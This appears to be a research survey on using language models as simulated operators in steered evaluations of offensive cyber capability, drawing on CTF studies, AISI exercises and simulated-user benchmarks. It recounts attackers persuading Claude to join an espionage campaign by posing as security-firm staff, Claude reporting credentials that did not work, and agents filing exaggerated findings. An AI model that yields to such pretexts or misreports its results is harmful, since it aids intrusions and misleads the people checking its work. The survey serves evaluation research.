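# Language models in place of human experts as operators in steered cyber capability evaluations

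## Steered cyber evaluations and why a model might play the operator

Evaluations of offensive cyber capability measure how well an AI system can break into computers. AI companies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them, often before a new model comes out, to judge how much it would help an attacker. The system under test is usually an agent, a language model that plans, runs commands on a machine, reads the output and plans again until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a work loop, and it can greatly affect how well the model performs. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of agents and ten professionals on a university network. GPT-5 outscored five of the professionals when run in ARTEMIS,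 the team's own scaffold, two when run in a second scaffold and none when run in a third.

Most tests are either capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks or cyber ranges. In a CTF task, the agent connects to a deliberately vulnerable server and scores if it returns a string hidden there (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Matching the string makes grading easy but gives no credit for getting close. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where the agent has to find its way from one to the next and may have to backtrack. AISI estimates that one of its ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

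Suppose an agent must retrieve a flag from a small website, where it is stored in a file that only the administrator can read. In an autonomous evaluation, the agent gets the address, the goal and a spending limit, with no further guidance. After each command, the scaffold sends a stock message telling it to carry on as it thinks best. If it spends the whole budget guessing passwords, it fails. In a steered evaluation, an operator reads the same output as it arrives and can replace the stock message with a hint, such as "stop guessing passwords and go back to the old backup you found". The agent still has to work out how to use the backup and run every command itself. Ghanem describes this arrangement at AISI, where a person gives hints between the agent's tool calls, and treats the result as qualitative information about how close the agent is to a solution.

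Help given before the work starts doesn't count as steering in this sense. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone, agents that wrote their own plan and agents that followed an expert's plan, but the expert fixed that plan in advance. The prompt alone also doesn't show whether an operator steered the agent. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the agent's instructions describe it as collaborating with a human operator and tell it to pause for direction, but the operator sent one message per session and the agent did the rest alone.

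### From typing the commands to giving the direction

In 2023 the roles were reversed, because language models could not run commands by themselves. In *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), certified penetration testers (people who break into systems with the owner's permission) did the typing. The model proposed a step, the tester carried it out and reported the output, and they repeated this until the model succeeded or got stuck. The testers had instructions to add nothing of their own, even when they saw an obvious mistake. GPT-4, the best of three models, broke into 5 of 13 machines and completed 95 of 182 subtasks. The testers still contributed some expertise, since they adjusted commands that suited an older version of a tool and used their own knowledge to work graphical programs. An operator who is only supposed to carry out the model's instructions therefore still has some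 effect on what the evaluation measures.

PentestGPT, the assistant that came out of that work, originally relied on a person to carry out its commands, but the current version runs them itself. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested both generations on three practice machines. The old version, with a person carrying out commands for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, finished one machine, while the autonomous version, running Claude Opus 4.8, finished all three. Because the model, the scaffold and the memory system also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the person. It does show that an agent no longer needs a human to type its commands. The human's remaining role is guidance, and Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, describe this change as a move from AI-guided humans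 to human-guided AI. Most of them work for a company that builds such agents, and the title's claim of "superintelligence" should be treated with caution, but their description of the change in roles is accurate.

### Why evaluators want a steered score, and why people are awkward to use

The main reason to steer a model in a cyber evaluation is that real attackers may steer theirs. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe an espionage campaign, made public by Anthropic in November 2025, in which people chose the strategy and directed the final removal of data, while the AI carried out the work inside the victims' networks. An autonomous score for the same model would leave out whatever those people contributed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, had already criticized benchmarks for concentrating on autonomous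 ability and neglecting attackers who consult a model as they go.

It is less certain how much human operators contribute today. In late 2025, *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the testing company Irregular, found that models still depended on people for goals, context and course correction. Agents have improved a great deal since. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an undated exercise on the institute's own cloud platform. The institute ran models both autonomously and with a security researcher who approved each action and pursued the best leads by hand. Both methods found the same obscure flaw, which took five chained steps to exploit. This suggests that an expert may not always add something, but the exercise produced findings to fix, not success rates, so it does not measure how much the researcher helped.

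An evaluator who wants a steered score needs operators, who are expensive. Lin and colleagues paid each professional a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours, which comes to at most $200 an hour. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that penetration-testing firms usually charge $100 to $300 an hour, while testers earn about $53 an hour on average. A modest evaluation with 40 tasks, five attempts at each and one hour of an operator's attention per attempt would take 200 hours, or $20,000 to $60,000 at the firms' rates. All of that work would have to be repeated for each new model. By comparison, one model found the flaw in AISI's cloud platform for less than £150 in tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

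Recruiting human experts takes time as well as money. Ghanem says that AISI bet early on automated tests partly because it often has access to unreleased models for only a short time, too short to do much recruiting. Results from human trials also go out of date quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported RAND's trial with 157 participants in May 2026. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer agents had solved every one of the trial's CTF challenges in under an hour each, with little guidance.

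Human operators also differ from one another. The ten professionals in the university study each reported between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities on the same network. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each reported by only one or two people. They were working by themselves and not steering agents, so the spread among operators could be narrower, if a good agent makes up for a weak operator, or wider, if skill at directing an agent varies more than skill at hacking. Either way, a score based on two or three operators depends partly on who was available. A session with a human operator is also hard to repeat, because someone who knows how a task ends cannot steer it afresh, and using a new operator reintroduces the differences between people.

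### The quantity being estimated

It helps to write down what a steered evaluation is after. Let θ(M, π) be the average success rate of agent M over a fixed set of tasks when the operator follows policy π. A policy is a rule for what to say next, including saying nothing, given everything the operator has seen. What the operator has seen may include private notes, meaning information such as the task's solution that the agent does not get. For N tasks,

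θ(M, π) = (1/N) × Σᵢ P(M solves task i while the operator follows π)

with the scaffold, the tools and the budget held constant. Three policies matter here. Under π₀ the operator gives the task and then stays silent, which is the autonomous evaluation. Under π_H the guidance comes from human operators, and under π_S from a simulated operator, a language model that plays the operator in their place. Then

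steering gain = θ(M, π_H) − θ(M, π₀)

simulation error = θ(M, π_S) − θ(M, π_H)

Adding the two lines gives θ(M, π_S) − θ(M, π₀), which is the improvement an evaluator sees when a simulated operator is added. This improvement is the true steering gain plus the simulation error, and the evaluator needs sessions with people to separate the two, no matter how many more simulated runs are done.

In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 40% of the tasks alone, 55% with professional testers and 65% with a simulated operator. The steering gain is 15 points and the simulation error is 10 points. An evaluator who had only the first and last figures would report a gain of 25 points and could not tell that it was too high. If the simulated operator gives worse advice than the testers would, the error is negative and the evaluation understates the danger.

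In these definitions, "the human operator" always means a stated population. θ(M, π_H) is an average over people drawn from some group H, such as professional testers, computer science students or complete novices. Suppose that novices in the same example bring the agent to only 42%. The same simulated operator then has an error of 23 points against novices. A claim that a simulated operator is accurate therefore means little unless it names the population.

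The choice of group depends on the threat being assessed, and skilled professionals are not automatically the right one. Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and found that an attacker's technical sophistication correlated at only 0.28 with the other components of the risk score. Anthropic caught these accounts and could study them in detail, so they may not be a fair sample of attackers. Still, the low correlation is a reason to estimate θ for several populations, and with human operators each additional population raises the cost.

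### Two models, or a person with a tool

These problems are the case for simulating the operator. A simulated operator is available at any hour and can run in thousands of sessions at once. The evaluator can reset it after each session so that it remembers nothing of the task, and can give the same operator, with the same instructions and notes, to this year's agent and next year's. Its replies will vary from run to run, but extra runs are cheap and average out the variation. The evaluator can also set the operator's skill: one version might get the solution, another a general textbook knowledge of the field, and another nothing. Lin and colleagues did something similar with written hints, giving ARTEMIS five levels of information about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. ARTEMIS found each of the four at one level or another, which suggests that it often lacked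 the idea of where to look rather than the ability to act on it. A few words from outside can evidently change an agent's score, so an evaluator would like to control those words exactly, and no team can set a human expert's knowledge that precisely.

One objection to this is that the score may not measure what a person with a tool would achieve. A simulated operator is a language model sending instructions to another language model, and agent builders already use that arrangement for its own sake. ARTEMIS has a supervisor model that hands out work to sub-agents, and the new PentestGPT, as Lovelace and colleagues describe it, has one model that picks the next task and another that carries it out. Without the label "operator", a simulated steered evaluation can look just like an autonomous evaluation of a bigger scaffold. The score would then measure what two models achieve together, which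 is still worth knowing because attackers can build such systems too. Unlike a person, the operator model may read every line of output, never get bored and phrase its advice in just the form the agent handles best. It may also share the agent's blind spots, which is more likely if both come from the same developer, and so fail to offer the one suggestion that an experienced tester would have made at once.

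Neither side can settle the argument without directly relevant data, which are missing. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published offensive cyber evaluation that uses a simulated operator, and no published study that compares simulated and human operators on the same offensive tasks. Unpublished work may exist, since Irregular, for one, keeps its test environments and evaluation designs private. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a related framework from MITRE. According to Cyber Security News, it distinguishes models that assist a person, models that work alongside an attack-simulation platform and models that operate alone. The framework classifies these uses but does not provide a stand-in for the person.

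The closest existing work is a method for generating training data. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, had one model play a CTF contestant while a second imitated the computer's terminal. The second model had a written solution and the flag, and it could insert a short hint that didn't reveal the answer when the first kept making mistakes or went off track. The team found these hints crucial because the player struggled to capture flags without them. So a model with private notes can steer another towards a solution, at least when the models also simulate the computer. Both roles used the same model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, and the hints came from the simulated terminal, with no attempt to sound like a human tester or to know only what one would know. A helper that is too good does no harm when the goal is to collect successful transcripts for training, as it was here, but it would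 inflate the score in an evaluation. Evidence on how far a simulated person can differ from a real one currently comes only from outside security, in agent benchmarks where a language model, called a user simulator, replaces the human customer or user.

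## What people do when they guide a hacking agent

A language model that stands in for an operator has to behave as operators do, and offensive security has few detailed records of that behavior. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They followed 41 of the 95 players in a 24-hour CTF on a university campus and logged what those players typed to an AI assistant. All 17 challenges were newly written, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training.

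The assistant gave players chat access to three Claude models from 2025 or earlier. It proposed commands and scripts, but the players ran them on their own machines, pasted back the results and submitted the flags. This setup is closer to the first version of PentestGPT than to an agent that runs its own commands, and some of what the players did would be unnecessary with a current agent. The players were also mostly beginners. Of the 41 players, 34 were undergraduates, 17 had never played a CTF and only three rated themselves as experts.

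The 168 chat logs contain 2,299 messages from 38 players. One trained coder labeled everything, then relabeled 50 logs three weeks later, and the new labels largely matched the first ones (a positive agreement of 0.74). The coder was therefore fairly consistent, though a second person might have read the logs differently.

### Delegation and quick approval

Before the event, 80% of players said they expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine solutions with it. In practice, delegation was the most common pattern, at 38%. The three more collaborative patterns (refining a solution jointly, asking the AI to check one, and rejecting its suggestions) averaged 16%. In just over half of the delegated tasks (210 of 398), the player handed over the entire challenge, typically by pasting in its text with an instruction such as "solve this".

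Players mostly did what the assistant suggested. They took a median of 23 seconds to read a suggested command, run it and send back the output, though most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a command before running it. When they approved next steps the assistant had offered, they took a median of 14 seconds. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and thought players were acting as little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

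Tang and colleagues report that people rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands, but their raw counts give a rate of roughly 4%, with 23 rejections out of about 520 suggestions of a command or code. The paper generally reports medians across participants, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that most players never rejected anything and a few did so several times.

The counts for other kinds of message are just as lopsided. The coder found 407 messages that contained almost nothing but command output, 340 bare approvals and 339 vague requests for advice, such as asking what to try next. Only 62 messages deliberately brought in extra knowledge. A message could carry more than one label, so these counts can overlap and give only a rough sense of the proportions. An agent that runs its own commands doesn't need an operator to relay their output, which leaves mostly approvals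 and vague requests, with an occasional piece of information. A language model instructed to act as a security expert might offer a considered suggestion at every turn, which would make it a much more active operator than most of these players were.

### What the more successful players did

Players with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their episodes, and those with low expertise in 27%. An episode is one task that the player set the assistant, which could be smaller than a whole challenge. These rates leave out 221 episodes, a third of the total, because the coder couldn't determine their result from the log. The rest were 212 clear successes and 230 clear failures. "AI expertise" here means the number of security challenges a player reported having solved with AI before. Players who had solved many probably knew more about security too, so the gap between the two groups doesn't isolate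 skill at directing a model.

In the logs, the better operators told the assistant what they thought was going on, which directions looked promising and what they had already observed. One high-scoring team, for example, pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. The better operators also selected the relevant output and error messages, while weaker teams pasted in output with little context. On a hardware challenge that had defeated three agents working alone, one team added pointed questions and background knowledge and got further than any of those agents, solving the whole first part. On a coding challenge, the same team pasted in the text, added nothing and did no better than the agents. Two challenges are very few, but because the team was the same in both, the comparison suggests that its knowledge mattered more than simply having people involved.

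Poor operators can also make an agent look worse than it is. AI errors were more common in the logs of players with little AI expertise (42%) than in experts' logs (17%), and 91% of the refusals triggered by the models' safety rules occurred in novices' logs, although there were only 19 refusals in total. Still, if an evaluator wants to know what novices could do with a model, a simulated novice who always words requests sensibly would miss some failures that real novices run into.

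### Answer shopping and fruitless loops

After a wrong answer, the lowest-scoring players often delegated the whole challenge again with no new information, hoping that the model's randomness would produce a better answer. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping". Among the lowest-scoring teams and those with the least security knowledge, 23% of full delegations were followed by another full delegation of the same challenge. These players stayed in the same conversation, where earlier wrong answers could influence the next one. Repeated sampling can be a sensible strategy if each attempt starts fresh.

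The paper is unclear about how badly this worked. Its body gives a success rate of 13%, about half the novices' overall rate of 27%. But its appendix defines the same 13% as the share of repeats that occurred alongside a failure, which would mean nearly the opposite. The behavior itself is well documented, but the 13% should be checked against the logs before it is used in a simulation.

Other players seemed to be making progress but were stuck. They gave the assistant too little context at the start, it chose a wrong approach, and the two spent many turns fixing errors without asking whether the approach was right. The challenge author saw the same failure in agents working alone, so an operator who can't recognize a hopeless approach can't help an agent abandon it. Once players no longer understood the problem, they repeatedly asked for explanations or demanded the flag, and the assistant's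 suggestions became less useful.

Inexperience didn't always lead to this. One player who reported no knowledge in any CTF category kept asking the assistant to explain things, used the answers to set it better tasks, and finished second among the players with no experience. Over the 24 hours, lower-scoring teams handed over increasingly large pieces of work, while higher-scoring teams tended to delegate whole challenges early, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later broke the harder ones into parts. One fixed instruction such as "you are a novice" wouldn't capture the differences among players or the changes over time.

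### Pair hacking

Four agents also attempted the 17 challenges without human help, with up to three attempts at each. The best, a proprietary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Tang and colleagues conclude that people were often the bottleneck in the collaboration. But the agents could run commands themselves, while the players' assistant had to wait for a person, so the result doesn't show that a person guiding the best agent would have held it back.

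In a second test, the researchers asked the agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time in "pair hacking" mode. In this mode, the agent does most of the work while a person watches and occasionally steps in to send a hint, install a tool or perform an action for the agent. The agent solved two more challenges, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it first among both humans and agents. The two were worth 800 points together, so one must have been easy and the other medium. The remaining hard challenge stayed unsolved.

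The paper describes one of the two successes in detail. The agent had to recover a password from a program with a graphical interface, but its sandbox had no display. Working alone, it had spent its whole budget trying to get the program to run. The person stepped in three times:

- **Breaking a loop.** The person told the agent to give up on running the program and to study its code instead.
- **Supplying a missing resource.** The agent needed a standard list of passwords, which a firewall stopped it from downloading, so the person provided the file by hand.
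- **Widening the search.** After verifying the agent's work on the decryption, the person prompted it to inspect more of the code, where it found the part it had overlooked.

The agent then did the rest. A person could have given the first and third interventions as one-sentence advice, but no advice would have got the file past the firewall. The missing display and the firewall were features of the test environment and had little to do with the security problem. An evaluator who provided a display and the password list from the start might have seen much of the same improvement in an autonomous run. Some of the apparent gain from steering can therefore come from fixing the test environment.

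With steering, the agent's score rose from 12 of 17 challenges to 14, a nominal steering gain of 12 percentage points. That figure assumes steering would not have made the agent fail any of the first 12, which nobody tested. The other five challenges were chosen because the agent had failed them, so chance could raise the score but not lower it. A fair comparison would have given the agent another unaided attempt with the same extra time and budget. The operators had also built the agent, so they knew how it behaved better than an ordinary tester or attacker would. The test shows what help can look like, but it is far too small to measure how much help improves results.

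### Other records of people helping a stuck agent

*Feyospace-v1* (2026) also shows people giving short, occasional help. It describes a way to produce training data for models that write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. When the model got stuck, a human expert supplied only the missing step, which took an average of 3.6 turns per environment. The team kept only runs that ended in a working exploit, so the data leave out unsuccessful help.

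*PenTest2.0* (2025) describes a tool that lets the user add a short suggestion to the model's next prompt, for example to avoid a command that has already failed. These suggestions made the model repeat fewer commands and often succeed faster. The user also had to approve each prompt before the tool sent it, largely because an early version without that check had run up large bills. Approval in a steered session may therefore be unrelated to the quality of the agent's plan.

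The failures that Lovelace and colleagues reviewed suggest why a short hint can be enough. In the stalled runs of the older PentestGPT, the agent already had evidence pointing to a way forward but never turned it into a concrete plan. The person at the keyboard had instructions not to help. They could describe what was on a graphical screen and could stop a command after 30 minutes, or earlier if its output showed a persistent failure, but not because the strategy looked unpromising. A steering operator would have contributed mainly by judging whether a strategy was promising.

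Rough figures for how often people give each kind of help have to come from outside security. *Atria Dawn* (2026) gathered participants' recollections of the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks with AI agents. Human intervention got the work moving again in 76% of 588 cases, and the agent recovered by itself in 23%. People added context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of all cases, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% and took over in 0.7%. People may remember their own interventions better than the agent's quiet recoveries, and a hacking agent probably meets more blocked networks and broken tools than an office agent does. Even so, people helped far more often by telling the agent something than by doing its work, which makes a text-only operator more plausible.

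### Comparing levels of autonomy

If operators contribute so much, teams that combine a person with an agent should do better than teams with only one of them. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao et al., 2026) reports figures from a CTF held across the United States and Canada, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. It distinguishes three levels of autonomy. In human-in-the-loop work, people talked to a model and ran the tools themselves. With an autonomous framework, people could start, stop and watch the agent but not guide it. In hybrid work, which is closest to a steered evaluation, the agent acted by itself and people intervened selectively.

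In the main 2025 track, which had 16 challenges and lasted ten days, the results were:

| Level of autonomy | Teams | Mean challenges solved | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-in-the-loop | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous framework | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The difference between 7.7 and 5.5 is not reliable evidence of a gain from steering, because the teams chose their own level. Xi and colleagues warn that teams able to build an agent may have had more skill and experience, and they advise against reading the difference as an effect of autonomy. The two higher groups also had only five teams between them, and the table leaves out teams that took part without a valid solve. The best human-in-the-loop team, with eight, beat both autonomous teams.

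The pattern also varied by type of challenge. Hybrid teams averaged 44% on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), while the two autonomous teams solved none of those challenges. On web challenges, the autonomous teams averaged 50% and the hybrid teams 33%. With so few teams, one extra solve would change these percentages a lot, but they don't support the idea that human guidance always helps.

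The conversation logs from the human-in-the-loop teams look much like those from the campus CTF. A language model labeled 29 of 48 dialogues "AI-dependent", meaning that the AI led the problem solving, and these averaged fewer than two rounds. The seven "collaborative" dialogues averaged about ten. People checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12. Some of the more active operators used methods that a simulated operator could copy. One team asked the model for several possible approaches and then chose the most practical one. Another had the model propose only one input at a time and predict its result, so that a person could check each step.

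The organizers also had to decide what counted as the agent's own work. They invalidated an autonomous run because a person had given the agent a hint that named the weaknesses and explained how to use them. The agent recovered the flag, but nobody could tell what it would have found without the hint. A steered evaluation allows such hints, so it needs a record of each intervention and a comparison run with no interventions. Otherwise, the agent will get credit for the operator's ideas.

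### When a person and an agent find the same thing

AISI's exercise on its own cloud platform comes closer to professional work. Over two weeks, its staff looked for security weaknesses in a test copy of the platform, assuming an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. They also had a coding agent review the source code. During the exercise, an autonomous agent and a researcher guiding a model found the same obscure flaw.

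The shared flaw let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Because the researcher investigated partly by hand while the model kept searching, a success in the guided session would be partly the researcher's work. An operator who does part of the task has a quite different role from one who sends advice.

The exercise also shows that an operator's work can come after the agent has finished. Reviewing the source code took the least human time to set up, but it produced many exaggerated reports. Experienced engineers had to work out which ones mattered, and the method ended up taking more human time than either of the others. A CTF doesn't show this work because a flag is either right or wrong, but in a real system somebody has to check whether the agent's claimed success is genuine.

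### The division of labor in a real intrusion campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group used Claude Code, a coding agent, against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort.

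People chose the targets and built the software that ran the agents. They then decided whether to go from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full account, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, two to six hours of work on a stolen database needed five to twenty minutes of human attention.

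These are estimates by Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. It could see requests to Claude and infer from their speed that no person was typing them, but it could not observe what the operators did elsewhere in the same way. They may have spent hours discussing targets or testing access with other tools. The minutes are best read as time spent on the decisions Anthropic could see.

Even with that caution, they matter for the cost of a steered evaluation. The example in the previous section assumed an hour of an operator's attention for each of 200 attempts. If ten minutes were enough, the total would fall from 200 hours to about 33. One person could perhaps oversee several agents at once, although someone would still have to be available when an agent reached a gate. Simulating the operator would therefore save less money in an evaluation modeled on this kind of attacker than in one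 modeled on a tester who reads every line.

The operators also had to persuade the model to take part, which they did by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, and to check its claims. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that people had to step back in to check whether access was real, and that this slowed the campaign. A simulated operator who approves whatever the agent reports would agree as quickly as the student players did, but would leave out this checking.

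Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and finds that this arrangement has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state groups to individuals. In most of these operations, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Some criminals gave only a general goal and left the details to the AI, often without understanding the victim's systems. In one espionage group, the human mainly edited the written instructions that drove the automated work. Anthropic selected these cases as notable, so they can't show what a typical attacker does. They do show that an operator can have a large effect while saying very little during a session, and that some of the steering happens between sessions.

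### Which actions need more than text

The table below groups the actions in these records by what the operator needs to perform them. All of them require the operator to see the agent's work. An operator can set a goal or correct a plan by chat, but a simulated operator who could only send messages could not have supplied the blocked file in the pair-hacking test or checked whether stolen credentials worked. If the human operators in a comparison can do these things and the simulated one can't, the simulation error will include that difference in access as well as any difference in judgment. The evaluator can give both the same access, or limit both to text and repair the environment before either begins.

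| Operator action | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | A player pastes in a challenge and asks the assistant to solve it (Tang and colleagues) | Text only |
| Inject knowledge | A player points out an unusual delay in a server's replies (Tang and colleagues) | Text only if the operator already knows the fact; access to the system or an outside source if the operator must find it |
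| Correct | A person tells the agent to stop trying to run a program and read its code (Tang and colleagues) | Text only |
| Fix the environment | A person supplies a file that the firewall has blocked (Tang and colleagues) | Access to the agent's system, and sometimes to the outside world |
| Approve | A researcher reviews each action before it runs (AISI) | Text only for the decision; access to the system if the operator must verify a claim |
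| Stop | A person ends a command after 30 minutes (Lovelace and colleagues) | A control that interrupts the running command; text is enough only if the agent can read it in time |

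## How a simulated operator is built into an evaluation

An operator mostly reads output and writes short messages, so a language model can at least attempt the job. Customer-service benchmarks have used models to play the customer since 2024, and an evaluator can borrow much of their design.

### A simulated customer with hidden instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle customer requests for an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will only do one of these things, the customer wants whichever saves the most money. The instruction also describes the customer as sad and very brief. The agent has to learn what the customer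 wants through conversation, while following the shop's written rules.

Whenever the agent writes to the customer, GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and writes the customer's next reply. GPT-4 doesn't see the agent's database queries or their results. The conversation ends when it writes a stop signal.

A program then checks the result. The agent scores 1 if the shop's database exactly matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the agent must return only the bottle and mention two sums of money. This grading only works if the instruction leads to one outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each draft instruction, read the transcript and rewrote whatever was ambiguous. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. A simulated operator's instructions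 would need similar testing, because vague instructions could produce different guidance on every run.

Rerunning a task is easy with a simulated user. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, two estimates are available for k runs:

chance that all k succeed (pass^k) = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and the benchmark averages the result over tasks. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in all eight runs. The 25% figure matters for a shop because it needs an agent that works every time. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so pass@k is more relevant to a cyber evaluation.

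Simulated users are now common. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats benchmarks with simulated users as a separate class, and *T1-Bench* (2026) gives its users personas, profiles and goals. Simulated users don't necessarily behave like people, though. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) both tested this on τ-bench and found problems.

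### A customer who can also act

The customer in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers have a simulated phone. The customer has 30 tools for actions such as checking the status bar or switching off airplane mode, and the agent has 13 for the company's records. The agent often has to talk the customer through fixing a fault.

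The prompt limits how helpful the model playing the customer can be. The model can send one message or use one tool per turn. It can use a tool only when the agent asks it to. It must reveal information gradually and must not invent any. The agent sees only what the customer reports, not the customer's tool calls. Besides the stop signal, the model can signal that the agent has transferred it to someone else or that the customer's instructions don't cover the situation.

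Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks with no customer, giving the agent a written summary of the problem and all of the tools. Without the customer, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. So adding another party can lower an agent's score if that party controls something the agent needs. An operator who must approve every action, or who holds a file the agent can't fetch, could have the same effect, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the steering gain is positive.

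Tools also seemed to make the simulation more reliable. Reviewers found that the simulated customer made mistakes in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of shop conversations, but in only 16% of conversations about phones. Mistakes serious enough to prevent a solution occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the phone, which supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to keep consistent. However, the phone tasks differed in other ways too, and the reviewers examined only 50 of those conversations. They checked whether the model followed its instructions and sounded natural, which is a less demanding standard than acting as a real customer would.

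### GPT-4 as an adviser

*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to simulating an operator, who mainly helps the agent rather than asking it for help as the simulated customers do. Agents had up to five turns and two chances to submit an answer on each of 586 problems in reasoning, coding and a simulated household. In the baseline, the user only said when an answer was wrong. In the feedback condition, GPT-4 read the agent's work after each turn and wrote a comment. It was prompted to behave like a teacher and not give the answer away. The prompt also had a slot for the correct solution, which was empty by default but could hold private notes.

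The benchmark reports the success rate with feedback minus the rate without it, or θ(M, π_S) − θ(M, π₀), which is the same combined figure a simulated operator would produce in a cyber evaluation. GPT-3.5 rose from 36.2% to 51.4% with GPT-4's advice, while GPT-4 advising itself went from 69.5% to 68.8%. Models that solved the problems well didn't always give good advice. Advice from one version of GPT-3.5 lowered another version's score by 10.4 points, whereas advice from CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, the worst solver of the seven advisers tested, raised it by 3.2. These models are old, but the result is a good reason to test how well candidates for the operator role give advice, instead of just picking the one with the best hacking score.

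Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4's feedback with human feedback. They took 113 sessions, cut each off at a random turn, and had two people write the next feedback. Two other people judged GPT-4's version more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human version more helpful in 8.8%, and the two equally helpful in the rest. GPT-3.5 then continued the work, succeeding 32.7% of the time after human feedback and 33.6% after GPT-4's. On 113 sessions, that would be 37 and 38 successes.

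The judges strongly preferred GPT-4's feedback, but it made almost no difference to the success rate. Asking experts to rate a simulated operator's messages would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring what the agent does with them. The match in success rates is also limited evidence. With 113 sessions, chance could hide a real difference of several points. Each person also wrote only one comment per session, while an operator who steers an entire session can build on good advice or compound a mistake.

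### AutoPenBench's assisted loop

For offensive security, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, describe a loop that a simulated operator could join almost unchanged, although they used a person. The benchmark has 33 tasks, of which 22 are teaching exercises and 11 use publicly known flaws in real software. In the assisted version, the work goes as follows:

1. The operator sends a sub-task, such as finding the target machine and listing its services.
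2. The agent works on it alone. Before each action, a separate model call checks whether the sub-task is finished.
3. When the sub-task is finished, or the agent runs out of steps for it, the agent writes a report.
4. The software empties the agent's working memory and leaves it with only the report.
5. The operator reads the report and writes the next sub-task.

The operator can change the plan as the agent works. In one example message, the operator tells the agent to keep exploring. In another, the operator says that the agent has misused a particular weakness, doesn't yet have full control of the machine and should correct the mistake.

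Gioacchini and colleagues ran both versions with GPT-4o from August 2024. The agent had at most 30 steps on an exercise and 60 on a real-world task.

| Tasks | Number | Solved alone | Solved with assistance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exercises | 22 | 6 (27%) | 13 (59%) |
| Real-world | 11 | 1 (9%) | 8 (73%) |
| All | 33 | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

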